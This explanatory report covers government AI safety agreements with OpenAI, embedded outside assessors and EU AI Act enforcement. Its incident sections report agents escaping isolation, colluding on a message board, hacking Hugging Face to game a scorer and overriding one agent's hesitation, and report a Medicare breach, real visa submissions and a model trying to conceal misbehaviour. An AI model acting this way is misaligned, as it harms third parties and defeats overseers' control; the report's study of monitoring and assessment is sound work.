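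Japan had signed a similar memorandum with Anthropic seven months earlier. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the parties agreed to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate the abilities, limits and risks of their models. This is slightly firmer than agreeing to explore opportunities, but it does not include a promise to hand over a model.

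In August 2026, the OpenAI memorandum was still the newest entry in *活動(International)*, the Japan AI Safety Institute's list of its international activities. The list probably wouldn't include routine technical talks, so the lack of newer entries doesn't show that the work had stalled.

### South Korea's memorandum of June 2026

South Korea asked OpenAI for an agreement. On 26 May 2026, Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister at the science ministry, met OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* reports that the ministry had recently asked for a relationship between its AI Safety Institute and OpenAI that would include safety assessments and joint research. OpenAI agreed to consider the request, and three weeks later the institute and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding.

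The Korean news site Digital Today gives the fullest account of the memorandum. The institute and OpenAI will share knowledge about evaluation methods and benchmarks for "high-risk" fields. They will exchange technical information to develop tests that reflect Korean language and society. They will also work towards an evaluation system that other countries can use.

The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) calls the last of these a framework for evaluating AI "security", while Digital Today uses "safety". Korean, unlike Polish, has separate words for the two, so the difference probably arose in translation.

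The meaning of "high-risk" is less clear. It could refer to dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, or to sectors where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medicine and energy. The institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, spoke of AI's growing effect on critical infrastructure and national security, which fits either reading. The choice affects the institute's staffing, since tests on dangerous subjects require people with secret or specialised knowledge, while tests for those sectors require people who know how a hospital or a power station works.

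The language task is the most concrete of the three. An English test translated into Korean would catch some failures but miss others. For example, fraudsters in South Korea often telephone people and pretend to be prosecutors. A chatbot might refuse to write a fake message from an American bank but fail to recognise a script for such a call. Korean testers would immediately think to check for this, which OpenAI's staff in San Francisco might overlook.

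The institute and OpenAI signed before they had agreed on specific projects, and planned to settle the tasks and a schedule in later talks between their staff. NASK and OpenAI, by contrast, have not said when or how they will choose their first project.

OpenAI's Polish announcement listed the benefits of its earlier partnerships but named only the American and British institutes, referring to the others as "other public research institutions around the world". The Korean agreement was then four months old and the Japanese one nearly five, whereas the American institute had published its test of o1 less than four months after signing. This is weak evidence that the Asian agreements were progressing more slowly, which would be natural if they involve no early access to models.

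### The count of countries

According to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026), the Korean ministry said South Korea was the fourth country whose AI safety institute had a safety agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan. NIST announced the American agreement in August 2024. OpenAI has referred to a voluntary agreement with the British institute, but the memorandum Britain published in 2025 is between OpenAI and a government department. Japan's agreement came 18 days before South Korea's.

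In April 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the Canadian AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report on them, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. Solomon mentioned no memorandum, so the Korean ministry had reason to leave Canada out. But a tester may learn more from a company's internal documents than from a memorandum about sharing best practices, so signed agreements don't reliably show which institutes know most about OpenAI.

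The count leaves out several other agreements OpenAI signed with governments in 2026, because none is with a safety institute. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Singapore's ministry of digital development to support the country's AI strategy. Godde, in *Premier pens deal with ChatGPT developer on US trip*, reports a memorandum with the state of South Australia. In November, after the Polish agreement, OpenAI made a non-binding deal with Chile. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, describes it as a plan to explore training for officials and help for new companies.

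Poland is therefore probably the fifth country to sign such an agreement by the Korean ministry's count, and the first in the European Union, though another institute could have signed unnoticed between June and October.

In May, Asia Business Daily called South Korea the third country in the world to join GTAC, the OpenAI programme that CERT Polska credits for its access to cybersecurity models. If that is right, one Polish outlet was wrong to report that Poland was third in the world when it got access in July.

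### The wording compared

The table compares what the parties announced. The full agreements may contain more.

| Subject | Japan | South Korea | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Explore opportunities, exchange views | Share knowledge, exchange technical information | Explore collaboration |
| Evaluation | Methods and benchmarks, safety by industry | Methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields | Ways to evaluate more capable systems |
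| Vulnerabilities and safeguards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Ways to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards |
| Language testing | Not mentioned | Tests suited to Korean language and society | Not a stated task, but a research subject at NASK |
| Work across borders | Tests that can apply internationally | Tests that can apply internationally | OpenAI links the agreement to international standards |
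| Access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Publication of results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The South Korean agreement is described in the firmest terms. Its institute and OpenAI "will" do certain things, while the Japanese and Polish institutes will explore them. But the Korean wording comes from news reports of a ministry statement, and ministries often try to sound decisive. The memorandum itself may be as tentative as the other two agreements.

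NASK and OpenAI have agreed to explore more demanding work than the Japanese and Koreans have announced. Two organisations can compare methods and benchmarks without testing anything, but to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards, they have to choose a system and attack it. If the system is OpenAI's, OpenAI also has to change something afterwards.

None of the three announcements mentions model access, which suggests that OpenAI had not promised it. A government that had obtained access would have good reason to say so, and NIST announced the American institute's early access as soon as the institute signed its agreement in 2024. The parties could still arrange access for a particular project.

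Governments can publish agreements of this kind in full, as Britain did with its 2025 memorandum and Australia did with *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic*, which provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute. *About the arrangements*, a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that the government's arrangements with AI companies are not legally binding, involve no money and give no company an advantage in public purchasing. It describes them as "about signalling intent". NASK could answer several of the questions its agreement has left open with a similar statement of four sentences.

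### What a country gains

Knowledge is the benefit that all these agreements share. When Britain signed its memorandum in 2025, Reuters' *OpenAI and UK sign new AI agreement to boost security, infrastructure* (2025) reported that OpenAI would share technical information with the British institute to deepen the government's understanding of AI's capabilities and dangers. The Korean institute also expects to receive technical information.

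Such information can be valuable even without a new model. Suppose OpenAI reports that a model solves 60% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and an institute runs the same tasks and gets 35%. If OpenAI shares its settings, the institute can find the cause within days. It may discover that OpenAI counted half-finished solutions as solved.

South Korea gets access to advanced models through GTAC. Digital Today describes GTAC as a body for governments and public institutions whose members can use OpenAI's latest high-performance models for cybersecurity. The Korea Internet and Security Agency handles this work, so the country's AI safety institute doesn't automatically get to test the models.

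Poland has an advantage here because CERT Polska and the AI Safety Research Center both belong to NASK. But OpenAI gave CERT Polska access for defending software, so NASK should ask OpenAI before using that access to study the models.

An agreement with OpenAI can also raise a country's standing. The Korean ministry expected its agreement to strengthen South Korea's position in the international effort to verify AI risks and set standards for assessing them, according to The Korea Times. South Korea already belonged to the network of institutes and hosted its meeting the following month, whereas Poland has no seat of its own in the network and starts from a weaker position. Signing an agreement may help NASK get invited to a meeting, but other institutes will take it seriously only once it has results to show them.

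### What OpenAI gains

OpenAI gets help with languages and societies that its staff know less well. It can learn how its models fail in Korean from people whose job is to find such failures, and use their findings to improve a product it sells in South Korea.

OpenAI could learn still more by combining its partners' work. If a safeguard fails more often in Polish than in English, NASK alone can't tell whether the problem is specific to Polish or shared by almost all languages other than English. Testing the same requests in Korean and Japanese would help show which. The international network has run joint tests, and the Japanese institute's list of activities includes reports on the second and third, both published in July 2025. OpenAI could propose a similar exercise to its partners.

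The agreements also create goodwill in markets where OpenAI is growing quickly. On the day South Korea joined GTAC, OpenAI signed memoranda with K-water, the state water company, and KOTEC, which finances technology firms. The Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) reported that weekly South Korean use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had grown tenfold since the start of the year. An article in Digital Today covered both the continuing work with the safety institute and OpenAI's plans to expand in the Korean public sector.

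OpenAI has a growing partnership with Hitachi, which runs 15,000 systems that support essential infrastructure in Japan. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal* reports that Hitachi will use OpenAI's models to look for flaws in its software.

The Korean government, like the British one, has other interests in OpenAI that could make it reluctant to publish evidence of a serious weakness. The science ministry that requested the safety agreement had signed a broader memorandum on AI cooperation with OpenAI in October 2025. NASK could face the same pressure if the Polish government became a large customer of OpenAI. These interests do not make the safety work insincere, and OpenAI has good reason to want its products tested, since they run in waterworks.

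OpenAI's greatest long-term gain may be influence on how governments test AI. Its Asia-Pacific policy head praised the Korean institute's role in international discussions of responsible AI, and both Asian agreements include work on tests for international use. Reuters reports that OpenAI wants the United States to develop technical standards with other countries, drawing on the expertise of AI safety institutes, the bodies with which OpenAI has been signing agreements.

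Common tests would benefit the public because countries could compare their findings more easily, as EconoTimes notes in summarising OpenAI's argument. But a company can steer a test towards its own strengths without cheating. Suppose an international group is designing a test of whether AI agents break into systems they were told to leave alone. It could count only successful break-ins or also count failed attempts. Both choices are defensible, but a model that often tries and rarely succeeds looks much safer if only successes count, and a developer that knows its model's record will know which choice to argue for.

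An institute can protect itself by working with several developers whose interests differ. Japan's institute has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can ask each company to point out flaws in tests the other favors. NASK could do the same. A second agreement would also make it easier for NASK to publish criticism of OpenAI, because it would not be risking its only partnership with a frontier developer.

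## Agent incidents and OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

The attack on Hugging Face that Reuters and Stanciuc mentioned alongside the Polish agreement took place in July 2026. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so an institute that examines new models shortly before release would not have received it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. Its test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program to break into and a hidden code to retrieve as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

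The agents got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had a shared message board by 8 July, and from 11 July they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and together posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

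Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company's log of the attack had more than 17,000 entries, but the company found no sign that anyone had altered the models available for public download. At OpenAI, a security alert led staff to the agents on 19 July, and they linked them to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July, with fuller accounts in August.

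The attack apparently arose from agents cheating on a test that was partly impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

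The agents also influenced each other. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part.

The incident led to a lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Stanciuc.

In another incident, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue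 AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them, but the public often heard about a case months after it happened.

### What a test before release could have found

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

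OpenAI's own account supports this, because it describes two problems that an outside team with only a copy of the model could not have discovered. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had also seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

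Testing the finished product might even have misled assessors. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. If the unprotected model that OpenAI's staff work with did this in 5% of runs and the product did it in 0.05%, a tester who ran the product 300 times would have an 86% chance (0.9995³⁰⁰) of seeing no attacks.

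But outsiders could have foreseen some of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company did release, played a smaller part in the attack, and METR (2026) had published an assessment of Sol on 26 June. METR had learned from OpenAI that Sol tried to deceive or get around restrictions more often, and that one instance had tried to make another conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also warned that a traditional pre-release test can't show whether a model is behaving better or only evading the monitors better.

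A few months earlier, METR had taken a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessing how four companies used AI agents internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable models and the models' full reasoning. It judged it plausible that agents could start small operations without the company's permission. METR plans to repeat the assessment at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything. This approach is better for finding incidents like the one in July than a test tied to a release date, but it requires companies to give assessors much more access.

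NASK could contribute to one part of this with less access. Anyone who had seen the ExploitGym results could have asked why no model had solved 198 of the tasks, and what an agent was supposed to do when given one. Answering those questions requires the tasks and the scores, but not the unreleased model. OpenAI has used outside reviewers this way before. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), reviewers examined OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous someone could make its open model gpt-oss, and OpenAI changed the method after their comments.

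The Australian government was also not told promptly about the Medicare breach. Better tests might have prevented the breach, but they could not have sped up the reporting.

### The terms of September 2026

OpenAI published its terms for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains the two definitions on which the terms rest. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested with evidence, such as "our monitors detect agents that try to reach the internet". A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and states the assumptions and the remaining risk.

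The document names four areas for assessment and seven principles for assessing them. One area is the safety cases themselves. OpenAI wants outsiders to check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed the conditions they had set, and whether training rewards deception or cheating, all of which would have been useful to check in July.

Assessors would also try to get past safeguards with "grey box" access, which usually means having partial knowledge of how a system works inside. They would test whether the safeguards stop a model from giving people dangerous help with biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI also wants authorised tests under realistic conditions, including tests of how agents interact with access controls and isolated environments.

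The principles promise assessors enough access to challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. They also give a company time to fix what assessors find before publication, and let it request redactions.

Giving a company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it makes sense when the finding would help an attacker. There is less reason to wait if the company ignored its own rules, since no attacker can exploit that and the company may just prefer to announce the problem after solving it. A fixed deadline would limit the damage from delay in both cases.

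OpenAI doesn't yet claim to have full safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published six days later, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says the company doubts it can soon make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. For now, assessors will often be checking draft safety cases.

### The four embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work inside the company. Two are Apollo and METR. The others are Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

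| Assessor | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some lessons, but mainly findings for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors planned | OpenAI's general terms |
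| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, limited to released models |

OpenAI's agents had picked up some of their bad habits during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives the terms for both METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an assessment, which seems fair, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

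Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, or a redaction weakens a conclusion, Apollo can tell its readers so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models, the models' full reasoning, and many records of earlier training and tests. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

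The most troubling restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which included the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found another model like that one, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of a serious finding, because it receives the report without redactions. Assessors can also take disputes to the committee. It has some power over releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as testifying that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. So a serious finding could still stop a release, but the public would have to trust the committee to act on it.

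### Altman's promise

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce states that its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

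OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Von Arx has the stronger argument. In May, some employees had seen agents misbehaving, but the people who needed to know did not understand what it meant. An assessor could find such a gap by reading staff messages or talking to whoever was worried. A list of approved contacts is less useful for this because OpenAI writes it before anyone knows where the problem is.

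Even so, the terms are better than those of a year earlier. As of November 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and under the contract excerpts it published, the terms of the agreement were confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now publicly describe their conditions and complain about them. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act.

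### Why an assessor might soften its findings

All of these arrangements have the same weakness, which is easier to judge as a series of steps:

1. An assessor needs access that only the company can give.
2. The company decides how much access to give, both now and next time.
3. Bad findings can cost the company customers or bring in regulators, so it has a reason to prefer lenient assessors.
4. An assessor who hopes to return therefore has a reason to put a bad finding mildly or leave it out.
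5. Readers can't see the evidence, so they can't distinguish a minor problem from a serious one that the assessor has played down.

If all five are true, a favourable report from a dependent assessor deserves less trust than the same report from an independent one.

Researchers need OpenAI to give them access to study its internal models, but they need its help much less to test a product that anyone can buy. NASK could compare ChatGPT's refusals in Polish and English without asking OpenAI for anything. Transluce's terms clearly show OpenAI's control over access.

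The claim about OpenAI's preferences is only partly right. OpenAI first invited the METR team for two days, then invited it back twice and supplied much fuller records after the team pointed out gaps. A company that wanted a lenient report could have stopped after the first visit. OpenAI presumably wanted to understand why its agents had attacked another company, but it could have learned that from a private report, without the harm that publication might cause it.

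METR provides unusually direct evidence that dependence on companies can lead assessors to soften their reports. It wrote in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. Its motive was partly public-spirited, since nobody benefits if companies stop inviting investigators. Such a motive is harder to guard against than greed because the assessor can feel good about it. But dependence doesn't always lead to softening. The British institute published its unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra while still relying on OpenAI for access.

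Readers can't fully check METR's work either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts METR and Redwood's report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37. But OpenAI set the scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase other passages.

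When an assessor softens its findings, its favorable reports lose more credibility than its unfavorable ones. Suppose a model has an even chance of a serious flaw, and a good assessor would find and report the flaw four times out of five. If the assessor reports no flaw, the chance that one exists falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 6. If the assessor suppresses half of its bad findings, a clean report lowers the chance only to 3 in 8. A report of a serious flaw is as convincing as before, since a dependent assessor has little reason to invent one.

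### Using the company's products

NASK also depends on OpenAI for CERT Polska's access to cybersecurity models. NASK's director is responsible for both CERT Polska and the AI Safety Research Center. If the center found an embarrassing weakness in ChatGPT, he could see that CERT Polska's access might be at risk, and there would be a temptation to be tactful about the finding even without a threat from OpenAI. There is no sign that OpenAI has ever used access as leverage.

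An assessor's tools can also distort its findings. METR had six days on site and about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of tokens long, so it had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided free credits for this, which METR valued at about $400,000. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR noticed no lies from Sol but could not rule them out.

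NASK could avoid some of this by having another developer's model read all or a sample of the records and comparing the results. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It ran the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, which happened to give it an independent tool and also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. OpenAI might not allow its confidential records onto NASK's machines, but it could run an open model for NASK in OpenAI's offices.

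### Public money, published methods and several assessors

Defenders of such agreements can rightly reply that a public institute like NASK does not depend on the company's money, and this has some value. OpenAI seems to agree, since its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. But METR and Transluce don't accept payment from OpenAI either, and they have the same problem because they depend on it mainly for access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how the publicly funded British institute found a flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards before release but could not verify the final fix. A legal right of access might have solved that problem, but more money would not have.

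Publishing methods is a stronger reply when other people can repeat the test. If NASK published its Polish questions and scoring rules, a university in Kraków could run them on ChatGPT and find out within a week whether NASK had been too lenient. Outsiders cannot repeat tests of an unreleased model. METR described its methods and their weaknesses in great detail, but readers still have to take its word for what the records contain. In such cases it helps more to publish the conditions of the work. Transluce, for example, plans to publish the requests that OpenAI refuses.

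Having several assessors makes it harder for bad findings to stay hidden if they check the same thing. If two assessors each suppress half of their bad findings, independently of each other, both would suppress the same one a quarter of the time. But OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different subjects, and OpenAI intends to divide the work by expertise. That lets them cover more subjects but gives each less reason to fear contradiction. All four also depend on OpenAI, so they may play down the same findings for the same reasons. They could best check each other's work on monitoring, where Apollo will study whether monitors could detect a model's plans to subvert its controls and METR plans to test the monitors themselves.

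NASK could provide another check by repeating part of an assessor's work in Polish, for example by testing whether OpenAI's monitors still detect a misbehaving agent when it reasons or receives its instructions in Polish. NASK would need access to the monitors, and it should ask for the same right Apollo has to explain how OpenAI's restrictions affect its conclusions. It should also ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that nothing the AI Safety Research Center publishes will affect CERT Polska's access. OpenAI would lose nothing by agreeing, and a refusal would suggest that the access could depend on what the center publishes.

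## Technical standards and EU law on testing AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to OpenAI's models and fine the company if it refuses. A tester with that power has less reason to soften its findings than one that needs the company's permission. The international standards that OpenAI is promoting, and to which it linked the Polish agreement, would not give testers this power.

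### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI said it wants the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards (agreed ways of measuring and doing things) for frontier AI. The company is especially concerned with recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does a growing share of the research needed to build the next generation of AI.

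In *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, Constantin (2026) writes that the standards could measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) and how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company. A lab can now announce that AI writes most of its code, but people can learn little from that figure about whether humans or AI systems choose the experiments. Labs would have to measure the same thing before anyone could compare them.

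The standards would also determine which automated research should trigger immediate human review. An agent that runs a thousand small experiments overnight may not need review, but if it starts to change the program that monitors other agents, a person should review the change before it continues. OpenAI warned that careless RSI could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand. It called the Hugging Face attack a preview of such risks, though not a direct result of RSI.

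OpenAI wants common severity levels for incidents and common rules for tracking and reporting them. An OpenAI official said both should cover incidents in tests as well as in real use (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows why it is hard to agree on severity levels. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. The State Department processed none of them. The incident was trivial in terms of harm, but the model had left its test and acted on a government website. One company might classify this as a minor fault and another as a serious breach, so their incident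 totals would not be comparable.

The White House has begun to build its own reporting system. Hoefer writes that its new task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the process. American agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents the same month.

### Who would write the standards

OpenAI suggests running the work through the American centre, CAISSI, and national industry bodies, and building on the network of AI safety institutes. According to Constantin, it named institutes in Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Britain. AISI's list of the network's members includes the EU but not Germany or India. Poland is on neither list. OpenAI signed its agreement with NASK a month later, possibly as a way to bring Poland into the network,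 but neither side has promised NASK a place in it.

OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. The company compared this to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority.

OpenAI does support some mandatory rules in the United States. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that it wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. OpenAI's June blueprint, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would make the American centre's evaluations of the most capable models mandatory. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release.

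OpenAI's position may be shifting. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a newer plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This requirement is much closer to a licence. But OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check, and how much the plan would restrain developers depends on these details.

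### Companies as authors of their own rules

Common standards would help a small institute more than a large one. Britain has the resources to invent its own tests, while NASK would save months by adopting an agreed method and adding the Polish questions. Shared incident reports would let labs learn from each other's accidents. Common rules also weaken the excuse that being careful would put a company at a disadvantage to less careful rivals.

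The main objection is that companies would shape the rules that bind them. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards others use to measure their systems. OpenAI's proposal invites this by giving industry bodies a central role. The company also has a direct interest in the result. Building an automated AI researcher is part of the first goal it lists in the same document, and a strict rule on when such a researcher must stop and wait for a person would slow that work.

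OpenAI answers that the process should consult independent experts, academics and developers of both open and closed models, and should favour no company, country or business model. Consultation is a weak protection if the companies have most of the knowledge and can send the most people to meetings.

The objection matters less for how automated research is measured. Companies have to help define that, because only they have the records. But having the records doesn't entitle them to decide how much automated research is too much, or which incidents they can keep secret. Governments could accept the industry's measures and set the limits themselves.

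*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares several groups of countries that could write international standards. It rates the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, the statement from the summit where governments agreed to form the network, high on expertise and speed but low on legitimacy. Adding China raises legitimacy to medium but lowers speed to medium. According to the paper, the smaller group is best suited to standards that reflect shared values, such as safety thresholds, and the group with China to basic ones, such as plans for responding to incidents. This fits Curi's report that, in September, American and Chinese officials discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

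### What EU law requires of OpenAI

The EU's AI Act already contains binding rules on some of the same subjects. It applies to American companies that offer their models in the EU. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), everyone who provides such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

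Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which frontier models exceed. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, which include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
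- protect the model and the computers that run it against attackers.

To show that they comply, most of the largest developers follow a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had contributed to this code and endorsed it. So OpenAI also helped shape its European rules, but those rules are backed by a law it can't opt out of.

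The dates are easy to confuse because the EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the AI Omnibus. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI supervision enters the stage of real enforcement"), gives the sequence:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine those providers |
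| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, postponed by the Omnibus |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, postponed by the Omnibus |

The amendment therefore delayed the rules on uses such as sorting job applications, but not those on frontier models. Under the original Act, models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so it does not get this grace period.

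### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office can ask OpenAI for documents and, if these are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate a model itself. It can demand access through the usual programming interface or deeper access, including to the source code. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. Some may come from a scientific panel that advises the Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. NASK could in principle supply experts, though there is no sign that the Commission has asked it to.

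If an evaluation gives serious grounds for concern, the Commission can require OpenAI to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, which is the 3% for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Five days before these strong powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 people. The unit has to cover every frontier developer that sells in Europe, which is a good reason to borrow experts from national institutes.

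The Hugging Face attack showed how much the Office still depends on what companies tell it. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a corporate blog post". *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, states that OpenAI did notify EU authorities. Both may be true if OpenAI notified them after the post appeared.

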